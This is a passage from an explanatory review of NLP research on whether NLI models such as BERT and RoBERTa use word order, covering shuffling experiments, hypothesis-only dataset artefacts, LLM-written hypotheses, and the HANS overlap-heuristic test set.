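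Acceptance was much lower on the adversarially collected ANLI, where RoBERTa's P^c was 39.2%, 46.5% and 48.0% on the three rounds. This may reflect the model's weakness on ANLI rather than a need for word order in these examples. The model had trained only on MNLI, and its accuracy on normal ANLI text was 45.6% on the first round and about 27% on the other two, which is worse than guessing. Many of the correct answers from a model this weak are lucky, and those answers are unlikely to stay correct when the words are reshuffled.

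### Other tasks, and swapping two nouns

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, compared tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language understanding tests. They fine-tuned base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each task and kept only the examples that a model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of both labels. Accuracy was therefore 100% before any change, and chance was 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example or, in another version, swapped only two of its nouns.

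| Task | What the model decides | Still correct after shuffling (%) | Still correct after swapping two nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | whether a text entails a hypothesis | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| QQP | whether two questions are duplicates | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | whether a review is positive | 84.0 | 97.8 |
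| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7 | 71.8 |

Only RTE and QNLI are inference tasks, and the RTE figure rests on very few examples (144 in RoBERTa's case). To compare tasks with different numbers of labels, Pham and colleagues define word-order sensitivity as

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − *b*)

where *p* is the accuracy after shuffling and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means that shuffling changes nothing, and 1 means that it brings accuracy down to chance. RTE scores 0.49 and QNLI 0.21. By the same formula, RoBERTa large on permuted MNLI pairs would score (100 − 70.7) / (100 − 33.3), or about 0.44.

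Pham and colleagues also tested RoBERTa base on ANLI after training it on several NLI datasets, including ANLI. It reached 51% accuracy on normal text, and 57.7% of its correct answers stayed correct after shuffling, for a sensitivity of 0.63. Shuffling therefore hurts performance more on ANLI than on MNLI, even when the model has trained on ANLI, although its correct answers probably still include a fair number of lucky guesses.

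A good model should score much lower on CoLA when the text is scrambled, because the scoring keeps the original labels. Half of the examples were already ungrammatical, and they usually stay that way when shuffled. The other half became ungrammatical, and the models mostly classified them that way, which was scored as an error. The same pretrained models therefore detect scrambled word order very well when the fine-tuning task requires it, so high agreement on other tasks can't mean that they are unable to detect it.

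Swapping nouns is a harder test for a model than shuffling words at random, because the sentence usually remains grammatical. In one QNLI example, a passage says that Phillips managed the Apollo programme from 1964 until 1969. RoBERTa correctly judged that the passage answers a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. But it gave the same verdict, with 99% probability, on "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", which the passage doesn't answer. The figures in the last column aren't error rates, since some swaps leave the right answer unchanged. Still, examples like this one reveal more about how the model makes inferences than a random shuffle does, because the swapped question has a definite meaning and the model's verdict on it is wrong.

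*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the words of a sentence in GLUE can seldom be rearranged into another sentence with substantially different information. A scrambled sentence may therefore still carry much of what is needed to predict the label. This depends partly on the task. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that a variety of tasks outside GLUE do require word order.

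### How people do on the same material

Whether high agreement is a defect depends partly on how people handle the same sentences. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 450 altered MNLI pairs, 50 for each alteration, and to try to reconstruct the text. The workers chose the correct label for 35% of the altered pairs and 77% of 50 normal pairs.

The 35% covers all nine alterations. Three of them discard the original hypothesis and another three remove half of its words, so only the remaining three (150 pairs) are scrambled text in the strict sense. If the workers merely guessed on the other six, they must have got about 38% of the scrambled pairs right:

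(0.35 × 450 − 300 / 3) / 150 ≈ 0.38

Any accuracy above chance on the other six would make this figure even lower. The workers do seem to have done badly on scrambled sentences. But they also scored only 77% on normal pairs, compared with the human accuracy of about 92% on MNLI that Sinha and colleagues cite, so their results may not show what a careful reader can do.

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 permuted MNLI pairs to two experts on NLI, one of them a linguist. The experts labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs because the researchers used only permutations it had already labelled correctly.

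A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's usual acceptance rates. RoBERTa had labelled half of the 200 pairs correctly in normal order. On these, the experts scored 64.9% and 41.1%, while RoBERTa averages 70.7% over all permutations of such pairs. On the other half, which RoBERTa had labelled incorrectly in normal order, the experts scored 51.5% and 34.9%, while RoBERTa averages 38.3%. The better expert was therefore nearly level with RoBERTa on the first half and ahead of it on the second. This comparison may still slightly favour the experts, because the permutations that RoBERTa accepted could also be easier for people.

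Two people are too few to settle whether humans can label scrambled text, and their scores differed by 20 points, perhaps because one was more willing to guess from the words. But the results don't support a sharp contrast between models that can label such text and humans who can't.

### Models that can answer "invalid"

In all of these NLI tests, the models had to choose one of the task's labels, none of which meant "this is not a sentence". Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model given scrambled text should choose at random and with low confidence. Sinha and colleagues consider both this possibility and a model that treats scrambled sentences as meaningless and therefore always answers "neutral". It isn't obvious that a model should do either rather than infer what it can from the words. A reader can do that with the scrambled caption about the pets on a couch, and Gupta and colleagues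 instructed the crowdworkers to make this kind of effort.

The training data contained only normal sentences, so it gave the models no guidance on invalid input. Gupta and colleagues tried three ways to get the models to recognise such input. The simplest was to reject an input whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The second was to train the model to be uncertain about altered examples, by raising the entropy (spread) of its probabilities, and then apply a threshold. The third was to add "invalid" as a fourth label and train the model on altered examples with that label.

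| Method | Accuracy on normal MNLI (%) | Invalid inputs recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 83.40 | 57.95 |
| Training for uncertainty, with threshold | 86.11 | 89.22 |
| Extra "invalid" label | 85.44 | 97.10 |

Without any remedy, accuracy on normal MNLI text was 87.31%, so the extra label lowers it by about 2 points. On SNLI, accuracy is essentially unchanged (90.88% against 90.87%).

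After being trained to use the extra label to reject only sorted hypotheses, the model also rejected 99.4% of shuffled hypotheses and 99.8% of reversed ones. But it rejected only 29% of hypotheses missing half their words, so it had apparently learned to recognise wrong word order more than nonsense in general.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa large to be uncertain on one permuted copy of each MNLI example. Accuracy on normal text barely changed (90.8% against 90.5%), while Ω_max fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. The low Ω_max is surprising for a model trained to be undecided, because random guessing on each permutation would give almost 100%. A model would score near one third if it gave practically every permutation the same label, since that label would be right for a third of the examples. The label probabilities may well be almost equal, with one label always slightly ahead.

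Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) tested the most thorough version of the remedy in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*. For every normal training example, they added a scrambled one labelled "invalid". Some of these had their words shuffled individually, and others had chunks of two or three words shuffled, which keeps much of the local order. After this training on MNLI, BERT flagged over 99% of the examples with a fully shuffled premise or hypothesis, and over 94% when the chunks were three words long. It wrongly flagged only 1.4% of normal examples. The ability transferred to ANLI, which was not in the training data, and the method also worked in Arabic.

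These results are strong evidence that BERT and RoBERTa can detect word order, but ordinary NLI training does not reward them for treating scrambled text differently. A low agreement score after training does not show that a model uses word order to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

### Why rejecting scrambled text is not the same as using order

Imagine a classifier with two parts. One checks whether both sentences are in a normal order and answers "invalid" if they aren't. The other labels everything that passes the check, and it is a pure bag-of-words model. Using φ(*x*) again for the information that shuffling leaves unchanged, the classifier works like this:

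- if *x* is out of order, answer "invalid"
- otherwise, answer *f*(φ(*x*))

This classifier would reject all scrambled text and so look perfectly sensitive to word order. Yet it would give the same answer for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", because both are normal sentences with the same words. Any spurious cue that the second part relied on before would still work. Training a model to reject scrambled text could produce a classifier like this, since the scrambled examples don't teach it how word order changes the meaning of a valid sentence.

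The evidence suggests that training models to notice word order helps only a little. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then fine-tuned it on each task. Its sensitivity to word order rose by between 50% and almost 100%, but its average accuracy on normal examples rose by only 0.14 points on QNLI and 1 point on RTE, or about three of RTE's 277 examples. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried a similar first step before training a BERT-based model to answer questions about a text, but this didn't change its answers to shuffled questions.

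They also tested their NLI model on HANS, a set of normal sentences built so that rules based on word overlap often fail. In one part, the hypothesis is a run of neighbouring words from the premise, as when "The lawyer behind the judges smiled" is followed by "The judges smiled." A model can't tell from the words alone who smiled. With ordinary training, BERT recognised only 0.6% of the cases in this part where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. After training to reject scrambled text, it recognised 38.1%. In another part, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, the figure rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. These are real gains, especially in the first part, but a model that rejects over 99% of shuffled sentences still gave the wrong answer on most of the normal sentences where the structure decides the label.

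## Words in the hypothesis that give away the label

A classifier can label about two thirds of SNLI correctly without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. This off-the-shelf classifier treats a text as a bag of words and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words). It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results.

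This shouldn't be possible if the label depends on how the two sentences are related. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example of the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool," which contains nothing that favours one label over another. It follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neutral if the premise is about two girls playing basketball.

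These hypothesis-only scores are the main support for Gupta and colleagues' explanation. Rules that ignore the premise are easier to call spurious than most other evidence that doesn't depend on word order. It is less clear how much of the 84.56% accuracy after training on shuffled text these rules could explain.

### The cues for each label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

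PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means that the word carries no information about the label. Since *p*(word, label) / *p*(word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, the formula can also be written as

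PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(label | word) / *p*(label) ]

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports word counts for a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in the hypotheses, and 84% of these occurrences (about 1,467) are in contradictions. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the PMI between "sleeping" and contradiction is log(0.84 / 0.333), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. "Multiple" occurs only 37 times, but 81% of these occurrences (30) are in entailments, so its PMI for entailment is almost as high, at 0.89.

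A word as rare as "multiple" does little to help a classifier, and its score may be partly due to chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to each count before calculating PMI. After smoothing, "sleeping" has 1,567 contradictions out of 2,047 occurrences, and its PMI falls only to 0.83. "Multiple" has 130 entailments out of 337, and its PMI drops to 0.15. The words still at the top of the list are both fairly common and closely tied to one label.

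Words that give away the entailment label include generic nouns such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the premise mentions something more specific, such as a dog, a guitar or a beach. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and avoided mentioning gender by writing "person" or "human".

Neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail that is plausible but not in the premise. Typical words are modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", and superlatives such as "first" and "favorite". Many neutral hypotheses also give a cause or purpose, so "because" is a sign of this label.

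Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The list also includes "cat", as well as "sleeping" and "naked", which have a negative effect without being negations. A person who is sleeping isn't doing whatever the premise describes, and a person who is naked isn't wearing the clothes it mentions.

The length of the hypothesis is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Length is less informative in MNLI, possibly because its genres are varied.

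Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers wrote many of the short entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs. If the 0.2% applies to each of those two labels, a pair with this complete overlap is an entailment about 96% of the time, but only about 3% of all pairs have it. FastText couldn't use this pattern because detecting it requires the premise. Shuffling the words leaves the pattern intact, though, and models can learn a general rule about word overlap from it.

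No single word explains much of the 67%. "Sleeping", for example, appears in only about 3% of the contradictions in Proebsting and Poliak's sample. But there are many cues. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps, and kept those that occurred in at least 50 training examples. About a third of the SNLI training pairs contain at least one pattern that goes with the same label more than 80% of the time. For example, "video games" goes with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time.

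### Shortcuts and the example in the instructions

These patterns probably arose because workers wanted to write hypotheses quickly. SNLI premises mostly describe activities, so a worker can contradict almost any of them by saying that the person is asleep. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) lists the ten words most typical of contradictions in SNLI. Three refer to sleep ("sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps"), and another four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") indicate that somebody or something is absent. Poliak and colleagues point out that workers had no incentive to write less obvious sentences.

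Gururangan and colleagues also suspect that some of these patterns come from the example in the SNLI instructions, which is about two running dogs. Its entailment contains the words "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Its contradiction puts the pets on a couch, and in Proebsting and Poliak's sample, 81% of the 477 occurrences of "couch" are in contradictions.

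The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the example caused the habits. "Outdoors" is an obvious word for photos taken outside, and a purpose clause is an easy way to add something that might be true. The example also contains no negation, which is one of the strongest cues.

### Other datasets, and cues that are not artefacts

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, using a version of the recurrent model InferSent that receives only the hypothesis. On six of them, it clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Its largest gains relative to that baseline were on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MNLI, where it scored 55.5% on the matched validation set. These were also the only two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

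Like SNLI, the older dataset SICK draws on photo captions, but its sentences were derived from the originals with hand-made rules, and people labelled the pairs afterwards. Neither Poliak and colleagues' classifier nor a simple one that Tsuchiya tested did better on SICK than always guessing the most common label. Tsuchiya therefore suggests that letting people write hypotheses freely may be the source of the bias in SNLI. That is plausible, but SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, so a classifier has far fewer examples from which to learn subtle cues.

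The other gains in Poliak and colleagues' survey had various causes. In FN+, a program had made hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the road the system works", so ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not entailed. In a hand-checked sample of hypotheses that the classifier labelled correctly, only 20% of the non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the entailed ones. Shuffling the words would probably destroy much of this cue.

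SPR, whose hypotheses describe properties of the people and things in a sentence, is a different case. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%), partly because it learned what kinds of things can be sentient. A person would use the same knowledge. As Poliak and colleagues say, this isn't strictly wrong as language understanding, but it doesn't test inference from a premise. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect knowledge about the world as well as spurious correlations. In SNLI and MNLI, the words at the top of the lists seem to reflect writing habits much more than facts about the world, but some of the accuracy there may also come from judging how plausible a sentence is.

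### Which cues survive shuffling

FastText received pairs of neighbouring words, so part of its 67.0% may depend on word order. Tsuchiya's classifier did not have this information. It was a Naive Bayes model, which treats the words of a hypothesis as independent clues and chooses the label *y* that makes the following product largest:

*p*(*y*) × *p*(*x*₁ | *y*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *y*) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *y*)

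Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the words of the hypothesis. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so the model gives a shuffled hypothesis the same label as the original. It scored 63.3% on the SNLI test set and got between 61% and 68% right for each of the three labels. Most of what fastText learned from the hypotheses could therefore be learned without word order.

*HypoNLI* also found that individual words in the hypothesis help predict the label. A classifier that used only single words strongly associated with one label scored 60.2% on SNLI and 49.8% on matched MNLI. When Liu and colleagues allowed patterns of several words, it scored 64.4% and 52.9%. Word order probably accounts for less than the full gain of 3 or 4 points, because a model could learn some of the combinations without it. For example, "tall human" appears with the neutral label 99.7% of the time, and both words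 are still there after shuffling.

Shuffling weakens a few cues. A hypothesis containing "outdoors" is an entailment in 78.8% of cases, but one that consists of "A", any two words and then "outdoors" is an entailment in 95.9%. Capital letters also carry some information about order. Capitalized "No", which usually opens the sentence, indicates a contradiction in 95.8% of cases, while lowercase "no" does so in 82.7%. In the shuffled example that Gupta and colleagues printed, the opening word had lost its capital, so their shuffling probably removed this difference.

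Scrambling a hypothesis fully preserves its negation words, generic nouns and length, although generic nouns matter less in MNLI. Among words found in at least 200 MNLI training hypotheses, "Several" is the best sign of entailment, but only 54.7% of the hypotheses containing it have that label. Some words still strongly predict contradiction in MNLI, which is the label for 85.4% of hypotheses containing "None" and 79.0% of those containing "never".

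### How much of the result these cues explain

After training on shuffled text, Gupta and colleagues' classifier scored 89.44% on SNLI, about 22 points more than fastText achieved from the hypotheses alone. On MNLI, it scored 84.56%, about 31 points above fastText's 53.9%. The premise alone can't explain these gaps, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every premise. The extra accuracy must come from combining the premise and hypothesis.

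Another way to see this is to count only the gain over always choosing the most common label. The hypothesis cues that fastText found would give a model about 59% of the shuffled-trained classifier's gain on SNLI, and about 38% on MNLI:

SNLI: (67.0 − 34.3) / (89.44 − 34.3) ≈ 0.59

MNLI: (53.9 − 35.4) / (84.56 − 35.4) ≈ 0.38

So hypothesis cues could plausibly explain much of the success on SNLI, but they explain much less of it on MNLI, the dataset behind the headline result.

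The subtraction is rough, mainly because fastText is a weak classifier. Its score is a lower bound on how well the hypotheses alone can predict the label, because a stronger model might find cues it missed. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained BERT on the hypotheses of SNLI and got 70.1%. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, used RoBERTa large and got 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI.

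| Classifier | SNLI (%) | MNLI, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Naive Bayes, hypothesis only (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | not tested |
| fastText, hypothesis only (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| InferSent, hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| BERT, hypothesis only (Feng and colleagues) | 70.1 | not tested |
| RoBERTa large, hypothesis only (Saxon and colleagues) | 71.6 | about 60 |
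| RoBERTa base, both sentences, shuffled training (Gupta and colleagues) | 89.44 | 84.56 |

The gap shrinks to about 18 points on SNLI and 25 on MNLI when RoBERTa large is the comparison. This probably overstates how much the hypothesis cues contribute, since RoBERTa large is bigger than the model Gupta and colleagues used and was given the hypotheses in normal order. But replacing the 84.56% with the roughly 81% that Hessel and Schofield's RoBERTa reached from the words alone shrinks the MNLI gap further, to about 21 points.

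Even the smallest of these gaps is large. The hypothesis-only scores also rise slowly as models improve. Going from fastText to RoBERTa large, a far more powerful model, adds less than 5 points on SNLI and about 6 on MNLI. An even better classifier would probably score higher, but a further gain of 20 points is hard to believe.

There is a second problem with the subtraction, which works in the opposite direction. A score of 67% doesn't mean that artefacts give away the label in 67% of examples, because some of the correct answers are guesses. Suppose, as a simplification, that the hypothesis reveals the label completely in a share *k* of the examples and contains no clue in the rest, where the classifier is right a third of the time. Then

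*k* + (1 − *k*) / 3 = 0.67

which gives *k* ≈ 0.5. For fastText's score on MNLI, *k* is about 0.31. Real cues are matters of degree, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they are a better guide to the extent of the artefacts than the raw scores.

A model also may not use a cue that exists, since it may reach the same answer by comparing the two sentences. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper about AI judges that look for errors in other systems' work, makes the general point that a classifier's success with partial input shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. The gap of 20 to 30 points on MNLI is therefore closer to a minimum for the premise's contribution. To examine the models themselves, Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it had not.

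### What a hypothesis-only classifier can miss

The extra accuracy a model gets from combining the premise and hypothesis could also come from spurious cues. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each example, one for each label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't do better than chance on this dataset, because each hypothesis occurs once with every label. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading the label from the premise.

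Their other version hides the label from premise-only classifiers too. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F):

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

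Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but the pair of code words determines it completely. Scrambling the sentences wouldn't hide the code words, so a classifier trained on scrambled text could get a perfect score here without learning any inference, while every hypothesis-only classifier would fail.

Feng and colleagues looked in the real SNLI for naturally occurring patterns similar to planted code words. They gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. With the full premise, BERT scored 88.28%.

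They call this an artefact because a single noun seems useless to a human reader. In one example, the premise is about a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." Given only "camera", the model correctly predicted a contradiction. The most similar training examples, measured by the model's internal representations, were other pairs in which someone smiles at or holds a camera and the hypothesis mentions crying.

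The noun may be useful evidence, though. People usually smile for photos, so "camera" is weak evidence against crying. In the other example, the last noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." Someone who had to guess might choose entailment, because trains are common toys. The 4.5 points probably come partly from accidents of the dataset and partly from ordinary knowledge about words. Still, the artificial datasets show that a low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of spurious correlations, and that the premise's contribution isn't necessarily legitimate.

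### Whether newer datasets avoid the problem

Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers to check for these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for instance, builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained model similar to BERT. The cues have also turned up in several datasets that came after the discoveries of 2018. Saxon and colleagues trained RoBERTa large, or a Chinese BERT for the Chinese dataset OCNLI, on hypotheses alone and on complete pairs:

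| Dataset | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 33.8 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| SNLI, "debiased" version with generated examples | 35.5 | 65.3 | 95.6 |
| OCNLI | 36.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| ANLI | 33.5 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| CAugNLI | 33.9 | 39.0 | 84.7 |

ANLI's examples are so hard that the hypothesis-only model gets 89% of the accuracy of the model with both sentences, even though ANLI looks much cleaner than SNLI in the third column. For OCNLI, the figure is 86%. Saxon and colleagues found that the bias was in the premises in a dataset based on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, and a premise-only classifier scored 63.5%.

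CAugNLI comes closest to avoiding the problem. People created it by editing one sentence in an existing pair to change the correct label, so similar sentences appear with different labels. The hypothesis-only model scored about 5 points higher than always guessing the most common label, while the model with both sentences reached 84.7%. RoBERTa can evidently learn the task quite well when the hypothesis contains few cues to the label. However, a premise-only model scored 41.9%, so the edited premises contain some cues too.

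Deleting biased examples from an existing dataset is less promising. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves mostly neutral or entailed examples of the word. "No" then becomes a new artefact, a cue against contradiction.

Using language models in place of crowdworkers makes things worse, at least without further quality control. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that the SNLI workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. The individual pairs from GPT-4 were fine. In a sample of 300, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses from each source and tested it on all of them:

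| Source of training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI (%) | Tested on Llama-2 (%) | Tested on Mistral (%) | Tested on GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 96% of GPT-4's examples correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's. GPT-4's sentences are much more repetitive than the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. No word in the human-written sentences is nearly as dominant.

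The classifier trained on the workers' sentences also did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other hypotheses by the workers (72%). So GPT-4 must follow many of the same patterns, and more regularly. It probably didn't get them by copying from SNLI, because its hypotheses share few words with the originals for the same premises and labels. Classifiers trained on the models' hypotheses scored only 51% to 65% on SNLI, presumably because people use a wider range of tricks.

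The instructions may partly explain the give-away words, since many of those in the models' hypotheses also occur in the prompt, which contained the example about the dogs. For Mistral, the signs of a contradiction include "The", "sitting" and "couch", all from the sample sentence about the pets. This gives some support to Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion about the human workers, who saw the same example. A proper test would be to collect hypotheses with a different example and check whether words like "couch" still signal a contradiction.

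## Word overlap between the two sentences, and what a few added examples change

Cues in the hypothesis leave more than 20 points of MNLI accuracy unexplained, so models must also compare the two sentences. The simplest comparison is checking whether the premise contains the hypothesis's words, and this works just as well when the text is scrambled.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three rules based on shared words that a model might learn from MNLI. The broadest, the lexical overlap heuristic, is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still predicts entailment, but the hypothesis doesn't follow.

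The subsequence heuristic is the special case in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't mean that the actor danced. The constituent heuristic covers only runs that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The artist slept".

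Shuffling usually breaks up the runs of words that the two narrower rules depend on, so a classifier trained on scrambled text could learn little beyond the broadest rule.

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each rule applies. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Rule | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
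| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a separate rule about negation and still keep the rule about overlap.

Complete overlap is rare in MNLI, however. The 2,419 pairs make up only 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples, so the strict rule can't account for much of the 84.56% accuracy after shuffled training. For the same reason, ordinary validation data is a poor test of whether a model follows the rule. If the proportions are the same in the validation set, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict the rule, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

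### A test set where the rules fail

To test whether models follow these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, with 1,000 generated from each of 30 templates. One template pairs a premise of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [second noun] [verb]" with a hypothesis of the form "The [second noun] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three rules has ten templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one.

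The vocabulary is mostly words for people and for things people do to each other, which keeps every sentence plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" just because it is absurd.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. A model that always follows the rules will score 100% on the half where they are right and 0% on the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, along with DA, an older model that has no access to word order. Their accuracies on HANS (in %) were:

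| Rule | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong | DA, rule right | DA, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 | 99 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 | 100 | 2 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 | 97 | 3 |

BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set, so its ordinary accuracy did not reveal this failure. It did slightly better than DA on the pairs where lexical overlap misleads, but succeeded mainly on a few constructions. For example, on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", it recognised 39% of the time that the first sentence doesn't entail the second. It never did so on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

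Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the crowdworkers for failing simple control questions, the rest scored 76%, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI. Three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the rules don't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the MNLI training data. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. DA still reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, as expected of a model that doesn't represent word order. BERT can evidently learn these distinctions, but with so many examples of each template, it may have learned the templates rather than anything general about syntax.

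### A hundred training runs

BERT's results on HANS also depend a good deal on chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports on 100 runs of fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched validation data, and on average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

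On the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS, however, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. For sentences with the subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%, so the 0% in the original experiment was partly due to chance.

All 100 models had the same training data, but some followed the overlap rule much more consistently than others, so the presence of a pattern in the data does not determine how much a model relies on it. The models' validation scores did not reflect this difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models that failed on the overlap pairs as using a strategy similar to a bag of words. It also cites a finding that these models and the more successful ones lie in separate low-error regions of parameter space. The two groups seem to have learned different solutions that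 work equally well on MNLI.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in a much simpler experiment in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B training examples with two input numbers and one output. The output was always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, so the examples couldn't show which rule was intended. On new examples where the two rules gave different outputs, the model's answer matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7% of the time. MNLI is less ambiguous, but very few of its pairs distinguish the overlap rule from a correct use of syntax.

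Even the average model in the 100 runs used word order to some extent. HANS has both entailed and non-entailed pairs with passive premises, such as these:

- "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors".
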